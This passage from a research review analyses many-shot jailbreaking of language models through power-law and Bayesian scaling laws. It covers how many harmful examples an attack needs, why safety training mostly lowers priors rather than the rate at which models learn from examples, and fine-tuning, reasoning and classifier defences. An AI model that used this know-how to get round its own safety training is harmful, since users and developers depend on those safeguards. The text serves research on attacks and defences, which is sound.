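| α halved | 6.9 | 0.25 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| α cut to 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 billion |

Doubling C makes the model look a thousand times safer in a test with one example, but it raises the number of examples an attacker needs only fourfold, from 100 to 400. Halving α doesn't change the result of the one-example test, but it raises the number needed a hundredfold, to 10,000. At 100 tokens each, 400 examples take up 40,000 tokens, a small part of a current context window, while 10,000 would fill a window of a million tokens. If α were zero, adding examples would have no effect.

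A higher K would also protect the model at any prompt length. If K were 4.6, the chance of the harmful answer could never exceed 1%. Anil and colleagues name a lower α and a higher K as the two changes that would solve the problem.

The curve is a weaker guide to behaviour when answers are long. The negative log-likelihood adds up over every token, and the plotted values for the policy-breaking requests are in the hundreds. A model that complies will rarely produce the exact words of the test answer, so the value stays high even when most answers are harmful. The examples and the test answers also came from the same source, a model without safety training. Part of the fall in the curve may therefore come from the tested model learning that source's style rather than becoming more willing to comply. The personality questions avoid most of this problem because their answers are very short.

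The formula also fails for a prompt with no examples, where *n* is zero. Anil and colleagues tried replacing *n* with 1 + *n*/*n*₀, which gives a curve that starts at a finite value and stays nearly flat until *n* approaches *n*₀. This curve fit the results on the psychopathy questions well even with few examples, though they acknowledge that the extra parameter may be the only reason it fits better.

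### Harmless tasks and model size

Three of the study's findings bear on whether harmful and harmless examples work in the same way. The first is that the curves for six harmless question sets have the same form as those for harmful examples. However, Anil and colleagues measured the harmless curves on the pre-trained model behind Claude 2.0, before its safety training, so the two sets of curves come from different models. A shared form is also weak evidence of a shared cause, since quite different processes can produce power laws. Anil and colleagues show that even a much simplified model of attention produces one.

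Anil and colleagues compared five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning after pre-training. The larger models tended to need fewer examples before giving harmful answers. This is what we would expect if models give harmful answers because they learn from the prompt, since models that learn better from prompts should need fewer examples. The larger models also had larger exponents. In the invented case above, raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 would cut the number of examples needed from 100 to 46.

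The prediction was correct, but on some tasks model size did not affect the exponent. For an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, Anil and colleagues fitted a joint formula for size and number of examples. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on the GSM8K word problems, the formula was accurate with a single exponent for all sizes. Larger models started and finished at a lower value but learned no faster. The same formula did not fit the psychopathy questions. It therefore remains possible that larger models learn faster from harmful examples but not on some harmless tasks, which would make it harder to explain both kinds of learning in the same way.

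### What safety training changes

Third, Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised C and left α largely unchanged. They measured the curves at several points during supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce good answers, and during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers of its own. As training progressed, harmful answers became less likely at every number of examples tested, but adding examples still raised their likelihood about as fast as before.

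Reinforcement learning can also change how concentrated a model's probabilities are, which alone could raise the negative log-likelihood. To check, Anil and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to make them more or less concentrated. The best rescaling lowered the negative log-likelihood by much less than it had risen during training, so most of the rise must have had another cause.

A higher C may be enough to protect a model with a short context window, because a successful attack can require more examples than fit. This protection weakens as context windows grow and when an attacker combines many-shot jailbreaking with another kind of attack, which lowered C again in some tests.

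#### Training against the attack itself

Anil and colleagues then trained models directly on many-shot prompts, aiming for a model that behaves well whatever examples its prompt contains. Their supervised training set paired harmless and harmful questions with harmless and harmful example answers in every combination, and the final answer was always good. The training prompts contained 1 to 10 examples, and the test prompts contained up to 30.

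Before the training, examples of good answers made a good answer more likely, but after enough training they made no difference. Harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely, though their curve had a higher C than before and almost the same α.

A plausible reason is that the trained model already gave good answers about as reliably as it could, so examples of good answers added no information, while harmful examples still showed it something far from its usual behaviour. This matches the results on harmless tasks, where examples help most when they supply something the model lacks. The training had taught the model to behave well without removing its ability to learn harmful behaviour from its prompt.

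Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts also raised C for harmful answers and left α unchanged. The results for good answers are harder to interpret, because these became less likely during training. Anil and colleagues think this happened because the model's own way of answering had drifted away from the wording of the test answers. Changing the prompt worked better than any kind of training they tried.

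#### A result that points the other way

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training can lower the exponent after all. They first reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model Meta released in 2024, then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 prompts, including ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks followed by a proper answer.

The table shows the percentage of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate, with 100 prompts per test. The longest prompts contained 48 examples, except in the third set of harmful requests, where they contained 28.

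| Test set | No examples | 4 examples | Longest prompts | Longest prompts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2 | 42 | 96 | 0 |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5 | 4 | 44 | 2 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1 | 6 | 29 | 1 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1 | 3 | 21 | 4 |

The untuned model behaved like Claude 2.0: it produced insults after a few examples but answered harmful requests only after many. Fine-tuning almost eliminated both behaviours. It also worked on the second and third sets of harmful requests, which came from sources that Ackerman and Panickssery had not used in training. On these two sets and on insults, the fitted slope fell to about zero or reversed slightly, so adding examples no longer made a harmful answer more likely. On the first set, adding examples still had this effect, but the slope was much flatter than before fine-tuning.

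Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between their results and the earlier study's to the wider range of prompt formats in their training set. The studies also tested different lengths relative to training. Anil and colleagues tested prompts with up to three times as many examples as they had trained on, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 examples and tested none with more than 48. Their flat curves therefore don't show that the protection extends to prompts longer than those in training.

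They extend the remaining slope on the first set and estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. A prompt of that length would fit in Llama-3.1-8B's context window, which holds 128,000 tokens. They treat it as out of reach because they give the window as 8,192 tokens. Upasani and colleagues relied on the longer window in their tests with bank customers' questions.

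The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from its prompt. It saw between 1 and 64 examples, each a string of ones and zeros followed by a matching string of the words "odds" and "evens", and it inferred what to write as well as the untuned model did. Anil and colleagues had warned that if models use the same mechanism to learn harmful behaviour and harmless tasks from a prompt, it could be hard to suppress one without damaging the other. This result shows that it is possible, at least for a small model and short prompts, although Ackerman and Panickssery included some number-sequence tasks in the training set to preserve this ability. The result doesn't rule out a shared mechanism, since a model could use the same process in both cases and learn when to disregard its examples.

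Meta had already tried similar fine-tuning. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its report on the model family that includes Llama-3.1-8B, describes training on safe answers that follow examples of unsafe ones. According to Meta, this neutralised even attacks with 256 examples and hardly increased refusals of harmless requests. The safety results focus on the largest model (405 billion parameters) and come from internal tests that outsiders can't reproduce. Before Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model, it still gave inappropriate answers to between 21% and 44% of the harmful requests in the longest prompts. *PANDAS* found that harmful answers from the same model peaked at 64 examples, and suggests that safety training aimed at particular numbers of examples could produce such a peak.

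### Models of 2025 and 2026

Anil and colleagues say that Anthropic told other developers about the attack before publishing it in April 2024, and that it added defences to its own systems. The companies that released later models therefore knew of the problem, but there are far fewer measurements of these models than of the 2023 models.

The most informative results come from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied both the length of the attack and the amount of reasoning the models did before answering. OpenAI had not trained these models to resist many-shot attacks.

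Some of the tests used mathematics, where a successful attack is easy to identify. The prompt contained a problem and examples of wrong answers that the model had been told to ignore. In one version, every example gave the answer 42. Longer attacks succeeded more often, as they had on the models of 2023, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. At least over the lengths tested and where the rule was clear, the extra reasoning protected the models against long attacks, which safety training had failed to do for Claude 2.0.

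In one version of the attack, the examples showed the correct answer multiplied by seven. The attack failed when the model did very little reasoning, succeeded more often as reasoning increased, and then succeeded less often as it increased further. Zaremba and colleagues think the model at first had too little computation to follow the pattern. Bad examples can elicit a behaviour only if the model is capable of it, just as with a harmless skill.

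The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on harmful requests, but up to 25% of the time on a reworded version of the same requests, where more reasoning gave no clear protection. After reading the answers, Zaremba and colleagues concluded that many of these cases were ambiguous, because the policy did not make clear whether the model should have refused. If so, some of the 25% reflects disagreement about the rules rather than failure to follow them.

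These models were from 2024. In late 2025, *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* used many-shot jailbreaking as a baseline for another attack and reported success rates between 12.5% and 50% on four models.

Newer results are harder to compare with the older curves when filters outside the model also block harmful text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic uses separate models to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that reliably drew detailed answers to a set of harmful questions. Such a filter can block a long prompt full of harmful text regardless of how the model would have responded. An outsider who tests the complete system therefore measures the filter and the model together, and can infer little about the model's own C or α from a low success rate.

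Developers and evaluators appear not to have published how the rate of harmful answers changes with the number of examples for the frontier models of 2026, though they have published other measures of jailbreaking. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that develops AI tests, pools the results of many attacks on many systems. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. Three of the systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

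*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measures an attacker's effort by the number of times an automated system has to revise a request. With one such system, 247 of the 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step. When short attacks work this quickly, testers have less reason to build prompts with hundreds of examples. This may partly explain the lack of newer curves showing how safety behaviour changes with the number of harmful examples.

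The lack of curves doesn't show that the problem has gone away. *From Models to Services* (2026), a security survey from November, still lists many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that long contexts make possible. A low pooled rate could come from a higher C, which only means the attack needs more examples, or from a lower α, which would make added examples less effective. Only tests at several prompt lengths can distinguish the two, and those lengths would have to be much greater than in 2023. If examples are as long as those in Anil and colleagues' largest prompts, a million-token window can hold about 3,000 of them, some 14 times as many as Claude 2.0 received.

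## The view that examples are evidence about what is wanted

The simplest explanation that covers both harmful answers and harmless tasks is that a model uses the examples in its prompt as evidence about which of many possible tasks the prompt belongs to and which of many possible characters the assistant has. Each example fits some of these possibilities better than others, and the model's predictions shift towards those. More examples therefore move the model's behaviour closer to what they demonstrate, whether or not anyone wants it.

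The view that examples are evidence about what is wanted is the strongest case for a single account of performance and safety, because it needs no separate mechanism for jailbreaking. On this view, correctly sorted bank questions and harmful answers in a prompt change the output by the same rule, and the difference between learning and an attack lies only in how people judge the result. The view can also be tested, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, determines how fast the output should shift as examples are added.

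### Inferring a subject or a character

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". The researchers attribute this ability to pre-training. Online biographies typically give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so to predict such pages well, a model has to infer the kind of page from the first few words. Given a prompt, the model uses the same inference to identify what the examples have in common.

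Prompts that list examples differ from ordinary text, though, since a real biography seldom jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that the model still identifies the right subject as examples accumulate, as long as each example adds more information about the subject than the abrupt jumps between examples remove. They also trained small models on GINC, a collection of artificial text whose hidden subjects they knew. The models' accuracy rose with the number of examples and with the length of each one.

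A model can also infer a character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and later training refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. Anything the Assistant does is then evidence about which character it is. Models fine-tuned to slip insecure code into their answers went on to behave badly in unrelated conversations, but models trained on the same code did not if the training prompts had asked for it to be insecure. The paper's explanation is that insecure code is a sign of malice only when nobody requested it.

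Marks and colleagues cite research that found patterns in a model's internal activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. A trait's pattern becomes stronger when the prompt contains examples of the trait, and also when the model is trained on it. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how fully this explains an assistant's behaviour.

### From Bayes' rule to a curve

Suppose that a prompt could belong to only two tasks, the one its examples demonstrate and one alternative. Before any examples, the model gives them the prior probabilities ρ₁ and ρ₀. An example like those in the prompt has the probability P₁ under the demonstrated task and P₀ under the alternative. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence, so after *n* independent examples

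posterior odds = (ρ₁ / ρ₀) × (P₁ / P₀)^*n*

Each example multiplies the odds by P₁ / P₀. If an example fits both tasks equally well, this ratio is one and the odds don't change. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) illustrate this in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*. The pairs "Japan, Tokyo" and "France, Paris" fit both naming a country's capital and naming its largest city, so they don't settle whether the answer for the USA is Washington or New York. "Australia, Sydney" fits only the second task. A single example like this can therefore change the odds more than any number of examples that fit both tasks equally well.

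The model doesn't have to commit itself to one task. Its probability for the demonstrated answer is an average over both, with the posterior probability of the demonstrated task, *w*, as the weight:

P(demonstrated answer) = *w*·P₁ + (1 − *w*)·P₀

Arora and colleagues combine these two steps into a scaling law. They assume that all the examples are alike, and they add an efficiency coefficient, E, which lets an example count for more or less than one full step of evidence:

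P(*n*) = (ρ₁·P₁^(E·*n*+1) + ρ₀·P₀^(E·*n*+1)) / (ρ₁·P₁^(E·*n*) + ρ₀·P₀^(E·*n*))

Their paper writes this coefficient as K, but it is unrelated to the floor K in the power law. Each task beyond the second adds one term to the numerator and one to the denominator.

In an invented case, the demonstrated task has a prior of 0.001, the per-example probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and E is 1. Each example then multiplies the odds by nine.

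| Examples | Posterior probability of the demonstrated task | Probability of the demonstrated answer | The same, with a prior of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The first two examples raise the probability of the demonstrated answer only from 0.10 to 0.16, but the next two raise it to 0.79. After five examples, little doubt remains about the task, and the probability levels off just below its ceiling, P₁. Claude 2.0's harmful answers showed a similar initial delay, though it lasted for many more examples.

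A tenfold smaller prior moves the curve to the right by log 10 / log 9, or about one example. Even a millionfold smaller prior would move it by only about six. Under the power law, doubling C multiplied the number of examples an attacker needs by four, whereas here lowering the prior by a given factor only adds a fixed number. Changing E has a much larger effect. If E were 0.1, the curve would stretch tenfold, and the two tasks would reach even odds after 31 examples instead of about three.

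Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion about safety a year before Anil and colleagues published their attack. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, and the prompt shifts the weight on each. On this account, the prompt length needed to bring out a bad behaviour grows only with the logarithm of one over its prior probability. If training makes the behaviour rare without removing it, a longer prompt can therefore still bring it out.

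Measurements by Wolf and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may help an attacker in one respect. They estimated how easily the two components can be told apart, which determines how much each sentence counts as evidence. The estimate was about five times higher for a version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback than for a model without that training. They conjecture that, in general, this training makes bad behaviour less likely at the start but easier to bring out with each further sentence. In their analysis of conversations, each refusal the model has written also counts as evidence for the well-behaved component, so a user has to supply more text to outweigh it.

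### Instructions against examples

An instruction in the prompt is also evidence, but it usually appears only once, while each example adds more evidence, so the instruction's influence should fade as examples accumulate. Tong and colleagues proved that it fades exponentially in a model of prompting where every task has some prior probability. The one exception is when every example comes with its own wrong instruction and these are wrong in different ways. The influence of the instructions may not fade then, because each example brings new misleading evidence.

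*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) examines how many examples an instruction is worth. The task is to predict a number from five inputs, each multiplied by a hidden weight, with random noise added. Each example shows the inputs and the result, while a description gives approximate values for the weights. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, a highly specific description that is certain to belong to the task is worth about 106 examples if the prompt contains none, and 103 if it already contains 100.

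If one description in ten belongs to a different task, the same description is worth fewer than five examples at first, because nothing shows whether it applies. After 100 examples it is worth about 84, because the examples have given good evidence of whether to rely on it. In this setting, examples and instructions support each other.

Nguyen and colleagues then gave the problem to language models and stated in the prompt how specific and how reliable the description was. Every model used a highly specific description far less than the ideal predictor did when answering without reasoning, but most came close to the ideal when they reasoned first. The three models tested on unreliable descriptions also relied less on a description when the examples contradicted it. So newer models can weigh evidence almost as Bayes' rule requires, at least on a problem with explicit numbers, but most seem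 to need to reason first.

### Testing the law

Arora and colleagues first tested their law on GINC. They generated text from five artificial sources in equal amounts and trained small models on it, the largest with 114 million parameters. Then they plotted how the probability of the right continuation changed with the number of examples, and fitted four formulas to the curves: their own law, the power law, a variant of the power law that levels off at both ends, and an S-shaped logistic curve. They measured each formula's error as a share of the average probability.

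The formulas fitted the whole curve about equally well, with average errors of 0.0279 for the Bayesian law, 0.0274 for the power law and 0.0268 for the logistic curve. The Bayesian law extrapolated better. When Arora and colleagues fitted the formulas to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, its error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve.

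This advantage depends on how much of the curve the formulas are fitted to. With the first 10%, the power law's error, averaged over the five model sizes, was slightly lower than the Bayesian law's (0.042 against 0.044). The advantage also depends on a simplification, since Arora and colleagues reduced the number of parameters by forcing some of the per-example probabilities to be equal. The full version of the law, which follows the derivation more closely, had an extrapolation error of 0.182, the highest of all. The simplified law's better predictions may therefore be due as much to its having fewer parameters as to Bayes' rule.

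The fitted values are better evidence for the theory, because a formula could have the right shape even if its fitted values didn't match what they are supposed to represent. The five sources were equally common in training, and the fitted priors, though noisy, were roughly equal. Longer examples carry more information, and E was generally higher for them.

The Bayesian law did about as well as the other formulas on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on two sets of reasoning questions, three personality tests and a set of harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.168 for the power law and 0.160 for the logistic curve, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant.

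The errors differed widely between tests, which the averages don't show. For Llama 3.1 8B, the Bayesian law's error was about 2% of the average probability on the personality tests, 13% on logic questions and 19% on harmful requests. For the small model Gemma 2B, the error on harmful requests was larger than the average probability. The other formulas had similar errors. One formula can thus describe both harmless reasoning and harmful answers, but it is least accurate for compliance with harmful requests, the behaviour that matters most for safety.

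Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of real models is compatible with Bayesian learning. They don't claim to have proved that the models are Bayesian, because formulas not based on Bayesian theory fit equally well. A stricter test checks for a property that every Bayesian learner must have. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that the leading models of the time had one such property over short sequences but not over longer ones.

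### Safety training as a change of prior

If the parameters of the law mean what their names suggest, they can show what safety training does to a model. Safety training might lower the prior by making a harmful task less probable at the start, or it might lower the per-example probability by removing the model's knowledge of how to do the task.

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on text from just one of the five sources. Past a certain amount of training, the prior for that source rose abruptly. Modest training changed the priors a great deal but left the models' knowledge of the other four sources largely intact, so examples in the prompt could still get the models to predict text from those sources. Larger models needed more training before their priors shifted.

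They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. This changed the per-example probabilities as well, even for the source it was meant to favour. All four formulas fitted the curves less well as this training went on, so the law describes the method's effects less accurately.

Arora and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the base model that comes out of pre-training and the instruct model that Meta trained to be a helpful and safe assistant. The fitted priors for harmful requests and malevolent traits were lower in the instruct model, but with enough examples the posterior still rose until it levelled off. They read this as evidence that the training lowers the prior probability of harmful behaviour but does not reduce how readily the model learns it from a prompt. This is consistent with Anil and colleagues' finding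 that ordinary safety training raised C and left α almost unchanged.

The fitted values are less tidy than this conclusion, because the prior was not the only thing that differed.

| Test | E, base model | E, instruct model | Per-example probability, base | Per-example probability, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
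| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The ranges for the personality tests cover answers that show the trait and answers that don't. On these tests, E was less than half as large in the instruct model. The instruct model may still learn as fast, because the speed depends on E multiplied by log(P₁ / P₀), and the higher per-example probabilities could offset the smaller E.

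The values for harmful requests are harder to explain by a change in the prior alone. The per-example probability is the curve's maximum, so a fall from 0.85 to 0.39 would limit harmful answers no matter how many examples the prompt contained. But Arora and colleagues measured only the probability of one fixed opening phrase, so the instruct model may comply just as often and begin its answers differently.

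Even if ordinary training changes little besides the prior, more targeted training can largely stop a model from treating harmful examples as evidence about how the assistant should answer. After Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the same instruct model, adding more harmful examples had almost no effect on most of their tests.

### One formula for personas and relabelled sentences

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence that one account applies to both harmful and harmless behaviour. It uses log odds, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition, so the log odds of a persona equal its log prior odds plus the evidence from the examples.

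Bigelow and colleagues assume that the evidence grows as *N*^(1−α), where *N* is the number of examples, because earlier studies had found power laws in learning from prompts. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. If α is 0.5, 100 examples provide only ten times as much evidence as one.

They took this discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), in which Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues trained small networks on artificial tasks, such as estimating an urn's contents from the balls drawn from it. A combination of two Bayesian predictors matched the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without using the networks' weights.

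The experiments of Bigelow and colleagues combine examples with activation steering, a way of changing a model's behaviour from the inside. They recorded the model's internal activity for answers that showed a trait and for answers that did not, and took the average difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the model's activity while it answers makes the trait more or less likely. Because the same amount is added whatever the prompt contains, they treat steering as a change to the prior. The full formula is

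log odds = *b* + *a*·*m* + γ·*N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log of the prior odds, *m* is the strength of the steering, *a* is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The corresponding probability follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against *N*^(1−α).

The discount increases the protection a low prior gives. Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 1. With a prior of 0.001, the odds become even after about 48 examples, and with a prior of 0.0001, after about 85. A tenfold smaller prior therefore requires 37 more examples, compared with one more without the discount. The value of training that only lowers the prior thus depends heavily on how quickly evidence accumulates.

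In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B answered yes-or-no questions after reading up to 128 examples of an assistant with a particular trait. The five traits were psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. For each trait, the researchers combined 25 example counts with 29 steering strengths, averaged the model's answers over 100 random prompts at each combination, and fitted the four parameters *a*, *b*, γ and α.

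They then predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five traits. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the trait to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering towards a trait reduced the number of examples needed and steering away increased it, as expected if steering changes the prior.

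Bigelow and colleagues applied the same formula to a harmless task. The model labeled sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative, but the examples switched the meanings of the three labels. The correlation was 0.96, although the model needed many more examples to adopt the new labels than to adopt a persona. This task resembles the altered arithmetic on which models improved over hundreds of examples. The same formula describes both how a model adopts a psychopathic persona and how it learns new labels, as the single account predicts.

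The formula also fitted models of similar size from other developers and the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which took on a persona after only a few examples. The fit was somewhat weaker, with a correlation of 0.87, for traits the model was already likely to show, such as an interest in science.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem, because any formula that rises from near zero to near one at about the right place will correlate strongly with data that do the same. The researchers tested the formula on unseen steering strengths, not unseen numbers of examples, so the results show that steering shifts the curve predictably but not that the formula can predict what happens in longer prompts. They also fitted the parameters separately for each task and model, so the persona and sentiment tasks share the form of the curve but not its fitted values.

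The choice of tasks matters even more for over-prompting. Bigelow and colleagues selected tasks on which they expected the model to come close to 100% within 128 examples. That condition would have excluded a task on which performance peaks early and then falls.

### Why the demonstrated answer cannot become less likely

The law cannot produce such a fall. Its prediction is an average of the probabilities that each task gives the demonstrated answer, weighted by how probable each task is. A further example shifts weight towards the tasks that give that answer a high probability, so the average can only rise or stay the same.

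When E is 1, the size of each step has a simple form:

P(*n*+1) − P(*n*) = V / P(*n*)

V is the variance of the per-example probabilities under the current weights, and a variance is never negative. In the invented case above, V is 0.0444 after two examples and the demonstrated answer has a probability of 0.16. Dividing 0.0444 by 0.16 gives a step of 0.28, which raises the probability to 0.44, as in the table. Once a single task has nearly all the weight, V is close to zero and the curve is flat. The result holds for any number of tasks and any priors. Other positive values of E change the size of the step but not its direction. Bigelow and colleagues' formula has the same property whenever γ is positive and α is below one.

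The argument assumes that the examples are all alike. Real examples vary, and an unusual one can temporarily favour the wrong task, so the curve for a single prompt may dip. But these dips depend on which examples happen to be chosen, and should largely cancel out over many prompts. They can't easily explain why Gemini 1.5 Flash, on average over thousands of translations, translated code less well with 625 correct examples than with 25.

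Under this law, adding examples can lower performance if they demonstrate something other than the target behaviour. Suppose the answer the developer wants is the only alternative to the demonstrated one. In the invented case, its probability is one minus the earlier figures, so it starts at 0.90 and falls to 0.84 after two examples and 0.21 after four. Many-shot jailbreaking fits this description, and so may the composite questions on which examples of the simple tasks lowered accuracy.

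A mismatch between the examples and the target can be less obvious than that. In code translation, Gemini 1.5 Flash may have written code that worked less often because it copied the style of the examples. But the examples were correct translations, so they demonstrated working code as well as style, and the law does not explain why the model would pick up one and lose the other.

Other declines don't look like imitation. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost the pattern of labels in its software requirements, and Llama3-8B got worse at altered arithmetic even though all its examples followed the same rule. Something besides the weighing of evidence must have interfered here.

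Xie and colleagues found a hint of such interference in their artificial text, where some models did better with no examples than with a few. Their proof concerns what happens as the number of examples grows without limit, so it doesn't rule out an early drop in performance, and the unnatural joins between examples are one possible cause. This could help explain why a single example made GPT-3 worse at translating French, and why eight made Qwen2.5-7B worse at school word problems. It doesn't explain a decline that begins after hundreds of examples, when the evidence should have outweighed the odd format. Richer Bayesian models can produce curves that reverse, but they add assumptions to this law.

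The data supporting the law also come mostly from conditions where a late decline is hard to see. When Arora and colleagues tested real models, they filled context windows of only about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and discarded the last 10% of each curve because many of the models got worse near the end of the window. By comparison, performance on code translation peaked only when prompts reached about 22,000 tokens.

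## The view that a few examples select a skill and many teach a pattern

Some tasks need only one example, while others need many. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), a single example raised a model's accuracy on a knowledge task from 0 to 70%, and further examples added little. On a categorisation task, the model passed 80% only after more than seven examples. A natural reading is that the first task required task retrieval, since the model already had the knowledge, and the second required task learning.

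Lin and Lee (2024) developed a mathematical theory of this distinction in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*. Like the law that Arora and colleagues tested, the theory treats examples as evidence, but the performance it predicts can change direction as examples are added.

### Clusters of tasks

Lin and Lee replace language with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each task is a straight-line rule: the label equals the input multiplied by a slope, plus random noise. Each task also has its own typical inputs. The tasks in pre-training form clusters with similar slopes and similar inputs. A prompt gives the model several inputs with their labels, followed by a new input. The theory assumes a perfectly trained model, which averages over all possible rules, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

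The examples change this average in two ways. Re-weighting makes some clusters more probable and others less. Shifting moves the centre of every cluster towards the rule that fits the examples. Lin and Lee call it task retrieval when re-weighting has the larger effect and task learning when shifting does.

A hypothetical example shows how the two combine. Two equally common clusters have slopes centred on +1 and −1, with a variance of 0.05 within each cluster, and the label noise has a variance of 1. Every input is 1, so each label is the slope plus noise, and the inputs don't help identify the cluster. The correct answer is 1, but the labels in the prompt average 0.2.

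After *n* examples, the centre of a cluster moves from *c* to

shifted centre = (*c* + 0.2·*n*·δ) / (1 + *n*·δ)

where δ is the variance within a cluster divided by the variance of the noise, here 0.05. The odds between the clusters start even and become

log(odds of +1 against −1) = 8·*n*·δ / (1 + *n*·δ)

The 8 comes from how much closer the examples lie to one centre than to the other: (1.2² − 0.8²) / (2 × 0.05).

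| Examples | Probability of the +1 cluster | Its shifted centre | Shifted centre of the −1 cluster | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.93 | −0.89 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | −0.76 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.73 | −0.60 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.43 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The first ten examples mostly establish which cluster the prompt belongs to. Their labels are wrong but closer to +1 than to −1, so they raise the estimate from 0 to 0.65. By then the cluster is nearly certain, and further examples mainly move its centre towards 0.2. The error therefore falls and then rises. Lin and Lee call this bounded efficacy, because examples with biased labels help only up to a point.

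Re-weighting comes first because its initial speed does not depend on how tight the clusters are. Each early example adds about 0.4 to the log odds and moves the centres about 5% of the way to 0.2. If the variance within a cluster were ten times smaller, the first examples would re-weight the clusters just as fast, but moving the centres would take ten times as many examples. The theory therefore predicts a long retrieval phase for skills that appear in nearly the same form throughout pre-training.

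The clusters in this theory give every slope at least a tiny probability, so enough examples can teach any straight-line rule. However, *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) points out that examples can't directly select a task that had no probability in pre-training, though a model may still manage such a task by breaking it into familiar parts.

### When correct examples mislead

Bounded efficacy occurs only when the labels are wrong. In early ascent, the theory's other reversal, the labels are correct and the error rises over the first examples before falling.

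This happens when the inputs look like those of a different task. In the simplest of Lin and Lee's settings, one cluster has inputs around +1 and a slope of −1, while the other has inputs around −1 and a slope of +1. The prompt combines the first cluster's inputs with the second cluster's slope. On average, an example's input adds 2 to the log odds of the wrong cluster, while its label subtracts only 1 because labels in pre-training were noisy. Correct examples therefore tend to make the model more confident in the wrong rule.

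Retrieval dominates up to about 32 examples in this setting. The error then begins to fall slowly as the wrong cluster shifts towards the right slope. According to the formula for shifting, the slope needs about 800 examples to move halfway from −1 to +1.

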